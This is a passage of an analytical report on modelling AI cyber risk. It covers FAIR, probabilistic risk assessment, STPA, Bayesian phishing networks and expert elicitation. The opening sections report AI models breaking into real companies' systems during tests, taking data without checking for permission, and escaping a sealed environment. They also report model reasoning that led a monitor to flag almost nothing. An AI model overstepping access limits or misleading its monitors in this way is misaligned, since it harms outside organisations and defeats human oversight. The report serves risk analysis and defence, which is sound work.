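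The instructions made the open network more dangerous. The prompts described the network, but none of them forbade anything or listed off-limits systems, so when the description turned out to be false, a model could mistake a real website for part of the exercise. The Opus 4.6 version tried eight times to abandon its test, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run from the point where it lost its target and offered it a way to quit without penalty, the model took it every time. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable and to phrase limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet".

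Anthropic stopped the recorded runs at chosen points, edited the model's context and let the model continue from there many times. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 then acted against the real company.

| Text that Anthropic added | Share of replays |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company was a real, established business | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
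| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

In many of these replays, Opus 4.7 only read pages or user data. It went further in about 21% of replays when Anthropic added nothing, and in about 2% when Anthropic added the notice. Opus 4.7 had already identified the company as real, so more proof did not change its behaviour, which depended on whether it appeared to have permission.

Mythos 5 responded differently. At the point where it settled on its plan, evidence that the network was real raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it went ahead with the plan stayed at about 45%. An analyst who estimated risk from the model's written reasoning would have expected this share to fall sharply.

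Nobody was watching these runs live, although they lasted long enough for someone to step in. Anthropic generally ran automated reviews on a sample of records afterwards. It has since tested one of its after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 run. The monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which led the monitor to treat everything as simulated, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. But hiding the reasoning from monitors is not a general fix, because only the internal research model's written reasoning revealed that it had done harm.

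The harm also depended on the outside organisations' defences. According to Anthropic, the models exploited only basic weaknesses, and the two organisations it had made contact with by late July had not noticed the intrusions. The software repository's own security systems removed the harmful code within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 machines that ran the code belonged to security firms inspecting new software, which limited the damage.

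In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". By September it had also identified two faults in the models, biased reasoning about evidence and recklessness in pursuit of a task. At first it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Anthropic did not assign a percentage of the blame to each cause in either account, and there is no obvious way to do so when removing any one of several might have prevented the harm. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which has given the research group METR access for an independent investigation.

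### A tendency in place of a motive

Jackson and colleagues criticise cybersecurity frameworks such as FAIR for not accounting for AI systems as autonomous threat actors. FAIR defines a threat agent broadly enough to include them, but their probability of action is hard to estimate. A burglar's probability of action depends on incentives, whereas Claude needed the data it took only to solve the exercise, and the threat of prison did not deter it.

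For a model, the probability of action is a tendency, meaning the share of runs in which it takes a certain kind of action in a certain setting. The setting has to be part of the definition, as three figures show:

- In Anthropic's first review, six runs out of 141,006 broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500.
- In the UK tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%.
- In a simulation with an impossible task and a realistic but fake internet, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs.

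The first figure covers several models and many tests in which nothing went wrong with the target. The last comes from a test in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. Multiplying any of the figures by the number of times people use Claude would give a meaningless total, even though each may be a fair measurement. Anthropic does not know how often the conditions in its simulation arise in normal use.

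A model's tendency in one setting is also a poor predictor of its tendency in another. Mythos 5.1, a later model, took severely harmful actions in 33% of runs in the same simulation. In a second simulation, where it could finish a coding task only by probing the limits of its test environment, it never tried to. Sonnet 4.6 took severely harmful actions less often in the first simulation, in 27% of runs, but tried to cross the boundary in 70% of runs in the second.

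In every harmful run of the impossible-task simulation, the model's reasoning correctly treated the situation as fake in some way, so its rate of harm against real targets could be lower. But Mythos 5 had wrongly reached the same conclusion on the real internet.

Developers can change an AI system's tendencies through training, which defenders cannot do with a human attacker. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for stopping when a task was impossible. Staff found the version without these exercises more usable, and Anthropic released it, a decision it now considers a mistake. A version trained with a broader set of such exercises later had a median score of 2 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model (lower is better).

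An estimate of how likely a model is to act should be paired with an estimate of when it will stop. The internal research model stopped by itself, but when Anthropic replayed the moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each group of ten actions, it would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which assumption is closer to the truth.

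### Threat capability and resistance strength

FAIR's comparison of attack and defence still applies at some boundaries. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. Whether they could escape depended on their skill and the strength of the barrier. The comparison doesn't apply to Anthropic's tests, where the way out was open and there was no barrier to overcome.

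Both measures apply again at the outside organisations, but the victim is not a typical organisation. The internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and got into one. If one system in 1,000 has a basic weakness, the chance that at least one of 9,000 does is 1 − 0.999⁹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. A model that works for hours and is not limited to a particular target only has to overcome the weakest defence it finds.

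A rough formula for such incidents is therefore

harmful runs a year = runs × P(network open) × P(model acts outside the test) × P(monitoring fails) × P(some outside system gives way)

where each probability applies to the runs that got past the earlier conditions. With invented values of 50,000 runs, 1%, 2%, 100% and 50%, the result is five harmful runs a year. Closing nine tenths of the open networks would reduce that to 0.5, and so would a live monitor that stops nine tenths of the attempts. Doing both would seem to give 0.05. However, reasoning that leads a model to attack may also mislead a monitor that reads it, as it did with Mythos 5. The two failures then share a cause, like those of the reactor's badly maintained pumps, and the true figure is higher.

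### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

The formula covers one known pathway. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) offers a way to look for others. Its method starts from the characteristics of the AI system instead of from an attacker, so it can handle harm that nobody intended. The method sorts those characteristics, called aspects, into four groups. The last column applies these groups to the Opus 4.7 incident.

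| Group | Meaning | In the Opus 4.7 incident |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Pursue a goal over about 2,000 actions |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise that could enable harm | Knowledge of security weaknesses |
| Affordances | Inputs, settings and surroundings that let the system act | An open network and no live monitor |
| Impact domains | Where harm occurs: individuals, society or the biosphere | The privacy of the company's users |

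The assessor takes each aspect in turn, holds the others fixed and asks what harm would become possible if that aspect reached its highest plausible level. For the network, the assessor asks what the model could do with full internet access, even if everyone is sure it has none. Wisakanto and colleagues also ask assessors to consider harm from competence and from incompetence. Both were present with Opus 4.7, which was skilled at breaking in but poor at checking whether it was allowed to.

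The assessor then traces pathways forwards with event trees and backwards with fault trees. The event tree starts from the open network, where Opus 4.7 fails to break into its intended target, looks further, finds a company with a similar name, treats it as part of the exercise and copies its users' data. The fault tree starts from the stolen data and works back to the conditions that made the theft possible, which are that the company's system was weak, the model could reach it and had a reason to attack it, and nobody was watching. Working backwards is more likely to reveal causes outside the model, such as the choice of a fictional name that a real company already used.

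Because precise probabilities are rarely available, the method uses broad bands. There are six levels of severity:

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

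The $40 billion is probably a misprint for $400 billion, because the levels on either side equate each death with $10 million. Likelihood has nine levels. The top level covers odds of one in ten or better, and most of the others each cover odds ten times lower than the level above. For a pathway with several steps, the assessor estimates the probability of each step given the previous one. In a simplified example, Wisakanto and colleagues multiply the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it and that harm follows. When there is no attacker, the model's tendency to use the capability replaces the probability of misuse.

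The Opus 4.7 incident probably caused less than $10 million of damage, the minimum on the severity scale. Anthropic gives no cost, but the model obtained access to only several hundred rows of data. An assessor would therefore have to estimate how likely the same pathway was to cause a much larger loss.

The probability band depends on whether the probability is measured per run or over a period. Four runs in 141,006 is about one in 35,000, which would put the incident in a low band, between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. But the method uses the probability over a period, such as a year. If each year had the same number of runs and the same faults, about four such intrusions would occur annually, and at least one would be very likely. If one in 1,000 of them caused $10 million of damage (an invented figure), the yearly probability of a level 1 loss would be about 0.4%, two bands above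 the per-run figure.

A spreadsheet then converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9 and produces a report card. The card shows the highest level for each group of aspects and the highest overall. It also rates six kinds of damage to society, such as failures of infrastructure or government. A separate log records the reasoning and assumptions behind each estimate.

Taking the highest level prevents an average from hiding a serious danger, but it also gives a system with one pathway at level 6 the same overall rating as a system with 20 such pathways. When assessors disagree, the method keeps the highest estimate that remains after discussion, so the card's ratings tend to be cautious and do not give an expected loss. Wisakanto and colleagues revised the method with advice from experts in high-risk industries, but user testing of the version they describe was only beginning.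 They do not compare its ratings with later incidents.

### Accidents without a broken part

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts with how a system is controlled rather than with probabilities. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed it, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents can arise from interactions among parts that each work as designed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The lander's legs probably produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which engineers knew could happen. Although no part was broken, the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still descending.

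An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with commands going down and information coming back up. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe, and finally why that might happen. For the Opus 4.7 incident, a small version of the diagram looks like this:

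```
         Anthropic and Irregular
            |               ^
   task and |               | records,
    network |               | reviewed
   settings v               | afterwards
             Claude Opus 4.7
            |               ^
    actions |               | responses
            v               |
   Fictional target and, by mistake,
            a real company
```

In STPA, every controller acts on its beliefs about what it controls, and a false belief can make a reasonable command dangerous. Anthropic and Irregular thought the network was closed. When Anthropic later questioned Opus 4.7 at different points in the run, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it had permission to enter. The run's records contained information that could have corrected the testers' belief, but nobody acted on it during the run.

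STPA distinguishes four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Type | In the Opus 4.7 incident |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to give a necessary command | The testers set no limits on where the model could look |
| A command creates a danger | The model acted on a real company's system |
| A command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests only after the damage |
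| A command stops too soon or lasts too long | The run continued after about 1,800 actions without success |

The incident only partly fits Leveson's argument. The network carried traffic as its settings allowed, and the company's public website answered visitors as it should. But a model that attacks a company it recognises as real, without checking for permission, is not working as its developer intended. STPA still covers this case, because analysts using it treat a bad decision by the model as another unsafe command and look for its causes.

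Critics usually object that STPA finds causes but gives no probabilities. A company cannot use the table above to decide whether to pay for a live monitor or better network checks first, or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Leveson replies that engineers have no sound way to assign probabilities to design errors, and that an invented low number can lead them to ignore a real cause. That is a good reason not to discard causes early, but a company with a limited budget still has to rank them.

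*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) uses the method to check a published safety case for an AI agent working inside a company. The analysis identified causes that a less structured review might miss, but one example cannot show how many causes STPA itself misses.

The two approaches can also be combined, using STPA to list possible controls and experiments to measure the effect of each. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the missing command was a clear limit on where the model could go. In Anthropic's replays, an explicit ban reduced the model's actions against the company from 69% to zero. That figure probably overstates the ban's effect, because Anthropic inserted the ban close to the decision. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the limits immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in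 between. Anthropic saw the same pattern with Opus 4.7. A limit stated once at the start of a run of 2,000 actions may therefore be much less effective than the replays suggest.

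## Whether attack and defence can be estimated separately

Most of the calculations so far multiply a figure for attackers by a figure for defences and a figure for damage. That gives the right answer only if the figures are independent or the analyst has already allowed for their dependence. Terrorism researchers argued about this assumption well before anyone used it for AI.

The US Department of Homeland Security has used the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (Cox, 2008) argues that methods built on this formula can send money to the wrong places. Terrorists can look at the defences before they choose a target, so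 the threat to a site depends on how vulnerable that site and the alternatives are.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. A company's server is out of date half the time. Attacks succeed 90% of the time when it is out of date and 10% of the time when it is not. Attackers can check its state from outside, so they attack only while it is out of date, at a rate of 20 times a year. On average, the server faces 10 attacks a year and has a vulnerability of 50%, so the formula gives 5 losses a year. The true number is 9, because all 10 attacks come when the success rate is 90%. A second server is out of date just as often and has the same success rates, but attackers cannot tell when it is out of date. It receives 12 attacks a year at random times and suffers 6 losses, which matches the formula. The formula therefore ranks the second server as the greater risk, although the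 first suffers more losses.

The gap has a name in statistics:

average of (threat × vulnerability) = average threat × average vulnerability + covariance

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. It is 4 for the first server, which accounts for the difference between 5 and 9, and zero for the second.

### Attackers who do their own research

Attackers can also respond to the risk analysis itself. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defenders will have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they probably won't work. The third attack then becomes the most likely, regardless of which attack the experts ranked third.

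Keeping the analysis secret does not solve the whole problem. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance, and a successful attack under either plan would kill a million people if the defender had not prepared for it. The defender can spend the whole budget on preparing for B, which cuts the deaths from a successful B attack to 100,000, or split it between the two, which cuts the deaths from a successful attack of either kind to 200,000. Since B looks better for the attacker, a defender following a conventional analysis would spend the whole budget on B. But the attacker may be able to investigate before choosing. The table gives the expected deaths.

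| What the attacker can find out | Everything spent on B | Budget split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the middle row, there is a 60% chance that the attacker learns B would work and uses it. Otherwise the attacker uses A, which succeeds 30% of the time when undefended. If the defender spends the whole budget on B, the expected deaths are 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000, or 180,000. A defender who does not know which row applies can follow Brown and Cox's recommendation to choose the option with the smallest worst case, which here is splitting the budget.

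This calculation still multiplies probabilities, but it gives a different answer because it includes what the attacker might learn. Brown and Cox agree that a decision tree can represent that. Their example is therefore a much stronger objection to estimating the threat from the defender's knowledge alone than to breaking a risk into factors.

### Replies in defence of the formula

Brown and Cox were answering a 2010 paper by Barry Ezell and colleagues, who had called expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. Ezell's team argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time, and that terrorists are no different from floods or machines in this respect. In a later letter, Ezell objected that toy examples do not prove that the alternatives would work on real problems, and that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know.

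Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that one counterexample disproves a general claim, and that analysts cannot allow for knowledge they do not have. Both points are sound, but neither shows how often the formula misleads people in practice. In Cox's preferred alternative, as described in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then picks the defence that leads to the best result. This requires knowing what the attacker wants, which may be as hard to estimate as the probability of an attack.

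The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to organise the problem. It found that multiplying them works well for floods and earthquakes, but judged the product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It added that analysts could in principle estimate each factor conditionally on the others and still multiply, but that this would not capture feedback, where a choice that changes one factor then changes another. *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis* (Ayyub, McGill and Kaminskiy, 2007) had already kept a formula resembling the product but gave each term a clearer meaning.

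The Council's distinction is useful for AI because most of the cases above contain both problems.

| Case | Estimated separately | Possible link between them |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Hostile emails; filter; model | Well-written text may beat both the filter and the model |
| Ransomware and other cyberattacks | Gangs; attempts; success; damage | Profit attracts attackers, and losses prompt better security |
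| Worms | Ability; willingness | People who gain the ability may then find a use for it |
| Biological misuse | Attempts; delay from safeguards | Easier access may tempt people who would not have tried |
| Harm without an attacker | Model's actions; monitoring | The same reasoning may mislead the model and its monitor |

### One changed number in the office assistant

The assistant's expected loss was $20,000 a year, assuming the model follows 5% of the hostile emails that pass the filter. Suppose instead that the model follows 25% of the emails written well enough to pass the filter, and that nothing else changes. The expected number of losses rises fivefold, from 0.4 to 2 a year, and the expected loss rises to $100,000 a year.

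An analyst could make this error even with accurate measurements. Testers send 1,000 hostile emails through the filter, which misses 200 (20%). They then give the same 1,000 emails directly to the model, which follows 50 (5%). Multiplying the two rates gives a prediction that 10 emails will get past the filter and be followed by the model. The true number could be anything from 0 to 50, depending on how many of the emails the model follows are among those the filter misses. If the filter misses all 50, the model follows 50 of the 200 emails that reach it, which is 25%.

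In that extreme case the filter catches 80% of hostile emails and prevents no losses, because it stops only emails that the model would have ignored. Testing the filter and the model separately would not reveal this, so the testers would have to run them in sequence and count the emails that get through both.

### Four kinds of dependence

The emails are an example of correlated steps, where something about a single attack makes several steps easier. The AI that attackers use can have the same effect. Jackson and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a model that is good at creating malware is probably also good at avoiding detection. Asking experts for each step's success rate among the attacks that passed the earlier steps accounts for this correlation, provided that the experts actually picture those attacks. The other option is to estimate the correlations,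 but their number grows quickly, from 10 pairs for five factors to 45 for ten.

When defenders adapt, their defences come to depend on earlier attacks. Suppose attackers send the assistant's company ten times as many hostile emails, raising the expected number of losses to 4 a year. After the first loss, the company immediately restricts the assistant's permissions, which cuts the rate to 0.8 a year. The expected number of losses in the first year is then about 1.6. An analyst who holds the defences fixed would forecast 4, and would overestimate by even more in the second year. Attackers also adapt, and may find a way around the restriction.

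Third, the number of attacks depends on how profitable they are. If an attack costs a gang $10,000 to mount and a success brings in $100,000, the gang loses an average of $2,000 per attempt at an 8% success rate and makes $2,000 at 12%. A formula with a fixed number of attempts would predict 50% more losses at the higher rate, but the real increase could be far larger because attacking has become profitable. Conversely, pushing the success rate back down to 8% might end the attacks instead of reducing losses by a third. The gang might also move on to another company, which a government has to take into account even though the first company can ignore it.

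Finally, one AI model can help both sides, as when intruders and software makers use it to look for the same flaws. SaferAI assumes that defences stay fixed, which would be badly wrong for a large software company that had the model before intruders did.

These four problems need different remedies. Analysts can handle correlated steps with better questions or joint tests. They can represent AI's help to both sides by making attack and defence depend on the same underlying capability. Adaptation and profit involve feedback, so analysts have to model how events unfold over time.

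### A phishing network with both sides in it

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* shares some authors with an earlier proposal to put attack and defence into a single Bayesian network. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to phishing in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a study from the University of California, Berkeley. They wanted to replace thresholds worded in terms such as "meaningful uplift" with probabilities that people could monitor. Their sample threshold concerns AI changing attackers' methods faster than defenders can keep up.

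The outcome in the phishing network is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The table lists the main variables that lead to it, with relevant evidence from the study for each.

| Variable | Side | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI's command of language | Attack | Standard tests of models' abilities |
| Credibility of the lure | Attack | 54% of people clicked on AI-written emails, against 12% for ordinary phishing |
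| Type of attacker | Attack | Threat intelligence; studies of how much AI helps people at each skill level |
| Detection rate | Defence | A language model detected 97.25% of phishing emails, with no false alarms |
| Email filtering | Defence | Tests of filters on personalised messages |
| Speed of adaptation | Defence | How often organisations retrain their detection systems |

In a 2024 experiment by Heiding and colleagues, AI-written emails and emails by human experts both had a click rate of about 54%, and 2.75% of emails went undetected. For a skilled attacker, AI therefore mainly saves time, which affects the number of attempts more than their quality. Multiplying the two rates to get an overall click rate of about 1.5% assumes that the undetected emails are no more convincing than the rest, the same assumption that failed for the assistant's filter. The detector was Claude 3.5 Sonnet,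 and both attackers and defenders have had much stronger models since.

Evidence on the volume of phishing is harder to interpret. An industry group counted about 275,000 attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The first count predates ChatGPT by more than two years, so the comparison cannot separate AI's effect from other causes. Jackson and colleagues also warn that industry reports may overstate threats such as phishing to increase demand for security products.

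An analyst could combine such evidence with expert judgement by treating an expert's estimate as a small imaginary dataset. Suppose an expert thinks a filter misses 30% of convincing emails, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of 20 cases, so it counts as 6 misses out of 20. If a test on 80 real emails finds 40 misses, the combined estimate is 46 out of 100, or 46%. With more test data, the expert's opinion would affect the estimate less.

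The published network is an illustration. The Berkeley team reports that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities for the network, and does not use the network to judge whether any AI model has crossed a threshold. The network's final outcome is an opened email, so a company that wanted to estimate its expected loss would have to add what happens next and what it costs.

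A smaller network with invented numbers shows what a finished one could calculate. In it, attackers with strong AI write 40% of all phishing emails, and 80% of their emails are convincing, compared with 20% of other phishing emails.

| | Convincing email | Crude email |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all phishing emails | 44% | 56% |
| Chance that the filter misses it | 30% | 5% |
| Chance that an employee opens it, if it arrives | 50% | 10% |

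Convincing emails make up 44% of phishing emails. The filter misses 30% of them, and employees open 50% of those it misses. For the other phishing emails, the rates are 5% and 10%. The chance that an employee opens a given phishing email is therefore 0.44 × 0.30 × 0.50 + 0.56 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 6.9%. Multiplying the filter's average miss rate (16%) by the average chance of opening (27.6%) gives only 4.4%, because the emails that pass the filter are mostly the convincing ones.

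The same numbers can be used for the other kinds of analysis that Jackson and colleagues describe. If an email is known to have been opened, the chance that its author used strong AI rises from 40% to 70%. If every attacker had strong AI, the chance of an email being opened would rise to 12.1%. If defenders also used AI, and their filter then missed only 10% of convincing emails, the chance would fall to 4.1%, lower than before either side improved. Whether AI raises or lowers the risk here depends on how quickly defenders adopt it, which a model of the attack alone could not represent.

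A Bayesian network captures only the dependencies for which someone has drawn an arrow and supplied numbers. SaferAI also encodes its cyberattack scenarios as Bayesian networks, but treats the factors in them as independent.

### Loops and large tables

The arrows in a standard Bayesian network can never lead back to where they started. The reason lies in how the network calculates the probability of any combination of events, which is by multiplying the probability of each variable given the variables that point to it:

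P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | its parents) × P(x₂ | its parents) × … × P(xₙ | its parents)

Suppose attackers attack a company if and only if its defences are weak, and the company has strong defences if and only if it is being attacked. A model with arrows in both directions multiplies the probability of attack given the defences by the probability of the defences given attack. The product for "attack and strong defences" is zero because nobody attacks strong defences. The product for "attack and weak defences" is also zero because an attacked company strengthens its defences. The two combinations without an attack come to zero for similar reasons, so the four probabilities add up to zero when they should add up to one.

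In reality these events happen in sequence. A weak company is attacked, it strengthens its defences, the attacks stop, and it relaxes its defences again. An analyst can represent this by giving each year its own variables, so that this year's attacks depend on last year's defences and no arrow points back in time. But a network with six variables then needs thirty to cover five years, and the analyst must also estimate how strongly and how quickly each side reacts. As alternatives, Jackson and colleagues mention updating a static model often or simulating the attackers and defenders individually.

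The second limit is the size of the probability tables. A variable needs a probability for every combination of its parents' values. If an employee's decision to open an email depended directly on five variables with three levels each, experts would have to supply 3⁵, or 243, probabilities. With ten such variables, they would have to supply 59,049. Designers avoid this by grouping variables. In the small network above, the attacker's AI affects the employee only through how convincing the email is, which keeps every table small. Each such simplification assumes something about the world. This one would be wrong if AI also helped attackers choose gullible employees, since two equally convincing emails could then have different chances of success.

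### Asking for the parts or for the total

If dependence is so hard to model, experts might do better to estimate the total damage directly, as a critic whom the replies address only as Fabien argued in an online discussion of SaferAI's nine models. He proposed giving experts a full description of a new AI system and asking for the median yearly damage. They can then account for attackers chasing profit and companies improving their security, even if nobody has an equation for either. They can also consider emergency action by governments, or kinds of attack that no existing scenario includes. He wanted experts to explain their reasoning, with rough calculations where these helped, so that others could check it.

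Jakub Krys of SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on them more readily. When asked about total damage, each expert has to imagine a scenario, and two people may disagree only because they imagined different ones. Answers to narrow questions also show where the risk comes from, unlike a single total. Krys cited three studies from 1988 to 1996 that favour detailed questions, but conceded that they are old and may not apply to this kind of model.

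The critic doubted that easier agreement is an advantage. If experts agree on every part but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement. Krys's answer meets only part of this good objection. Clearer questions remove misunderstandings, but they cannot reveal what the formula leaves out. Krys accepted that the models' biggest drawback is probably that they are static, and that nobody knows whether the benefits of narrow questions remain once the estimates are multiplied together. Krys added that direct questions may not handle feedback any better, because they rely even more on each expert's mental picture of the world.

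The answer depends partly on how experts' errors combine. Suppose a model multiplies ten factors and experts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 on each. If the errors are independent, many cancel out, and the total is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If every error goes in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 58. A direct estimate of the total that is wrong by a factor of ten would be worse than the first result but much better than the second. Experts who share a general optimism or pessimism about AI would tend to make errors in the same direction.

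The worm survey used both methods, but its two sets of questions covered attacks of different sizes, so the gap between the answers does not show which method is more accurate.

The best method may also depend on the decision. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* expected the field to need several models, since checking whether a system has crossed a threshold is a different task from choosing a safeguard. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models may be useful even if their totals differ, as long as they rank the safeguards in the same order. Matching rankings are reassuring only if the models make different mistakes. In Brown and Cox's example, all models that ignored the attacker's research would support spending everything on plan B.

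### An experiment that could decide it

SaferAI hopes to try both methods and use the direct estimates to calibrate the detailed ones. Krys says it has not done so because experts' time is scarce and costs money.

A fair comparison would randomly assign experts to two groups and give both the same description of an AI system, its likely users and the current defences. One group would answer narrow questions, and the organisers would combine the answers with a formula fixed in advance. The other would estimate the total directly. Both would predict the same clearly defined outcomes with a set deadline, such as the number of mid-sized companies in a country that report a ransomware attack within six months. Some outcomes could come from exercises in which a team with AI attacks a test network while another team defends it. The defenders should be free to respond, because the critic's main argument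 concerns adaptation and a test against fixed defences would favour the formula.

The organisers would need many scenarios, because one method could easily come closer to the truth in 6 cases out of 10 by luck, whereas 60 out of 100 would be fairly good evidence that it is better. They should record the true value of each factor wherever they can and put those values into the formula afterwards. If the formula gives the right total, any earlier error came from the experts' answers, and better questions or better-informed experts might fix it. If the total is still wrong, the formula has left out something important, and more accurate answers to the same narrow questions would not help.

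## What data the analyses need and how their estimates can be tested

Experts need evidence to estimate a risk, whether in parts or as a total. Jackson and colleagues sort this evidence into experiments, historical records and expert judgement, and point out that experts who have seen no experiments or records struggle to give informed answers. The table lists the best available source for each factor in the earlier cases.

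| Factor | Best available source | Who holds it | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Threat-intelligence reports; court and police records | Security firms, police | Covers only groups that someone has identified |
| Attempts | Security logs; reports by firms that investigate break-ins | Targeted companies, security firms | Misses attacks that nobody noticed and most that failed |
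| Access to a capable model | Account records; tests comparing open and closed models | Developers, government institutes | Nobody can watch how people use downloaded models |
| Capability with scaffolding | Simulated networks; trials with human participants | Government institutes, developers | Networks are easier than real ones, but testers' scaffolding and budgets may be weaker than attackers' |
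| Strength of each safeguard | Attack tests on the whole system | Developers, testing firms | Depends on how good the testers are |
| User behaviour | Approval logs; planted test messages | Developers, companies using the AI system | Logs mix harmless and harmful requests; staff who expect a test are more careful |
| Damage | Insurance claims; surveys of victims | Insurers, victims, police | Favours large losses that victims report |

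No single organisation can fill in the whole table. A developer may know what an attacker asked its model to do but not what the victim lost, while an insurer knows the loss but rarely the attacker's tools. Public sources are incomplete too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, recommends M-Trends, a report that the security firm Mandiant bases on the break-ins it investigates. A break-in can appear there only if the victim notices it and calls in investigators.

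The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far downloadable models lag behind closed ones in hacking skill. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. An analyst modelling access can use this figure to estimate when attackers will be able to run a given capability without a developer monitoring them. But AISI warns that the figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

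### From a test score to a real attack

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a benchmark identifies a hazard but supplies only part of the evidence on how often harm will follow. The rest of the evidence concerns whether attackers will adopt the AI tool, which is more likely if it cuts costs, lets them attack more people at once, is easy for beginners to use or helps them evade defences.

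AI-written phishing seems to meet all four conditions, yet in early 2025 Lukošiūtė and Swanda found little sign of it in the records. The FBI counted no notable rise in phishing reports from 2022 to 2023. An industry group's count rose until March 2023 and then fell suddenly, a drop the group attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited attackers. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply, which would mean that testing how convincing an AI's emails are measures the wrong skill.

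The point about benchmarks still holds, but the evidence of low adoption is out of date. Attackers used AI at many stages in both the espionage campaign described earlier and the activity for which Anthropic banned accounts. The phishing counts were weak evidence even at the time, because if closing one service can reverse the trend, the trend could easily hide a moderate effect from AI. Swanda later helped write SaferAI's nine cyberattack models, which include several of the factors that benchmarks leave out.

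Tests have also become more realistic. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the institute's hardest range so far, the network of a fictional research company with strong security controls and no planted way in. The two OpenAI models gained control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. In April, the most notable success had been on a small, weakly defended network.

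A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15 hours and cost $168 (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). A hobbyist at level OC1 could afford that. But an analyst cannot use 100% as the success rate against real companies, because the range differed from them in several ways.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the measured success rate |
|---|---|
| No security team or AI responded to the intrusion | Too high |
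| AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects passwords | Too high |
| A router error let the models reach protected services directly | Too high |
| The developer's safeguards were off | Too high for the public version |
| No human guided the model, and better scaffolding might have helped | Too low |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Unclear |

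The sizes of these effects are unknown, so the analyst cannot simply correct for them. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which an estimate of uplift needs.

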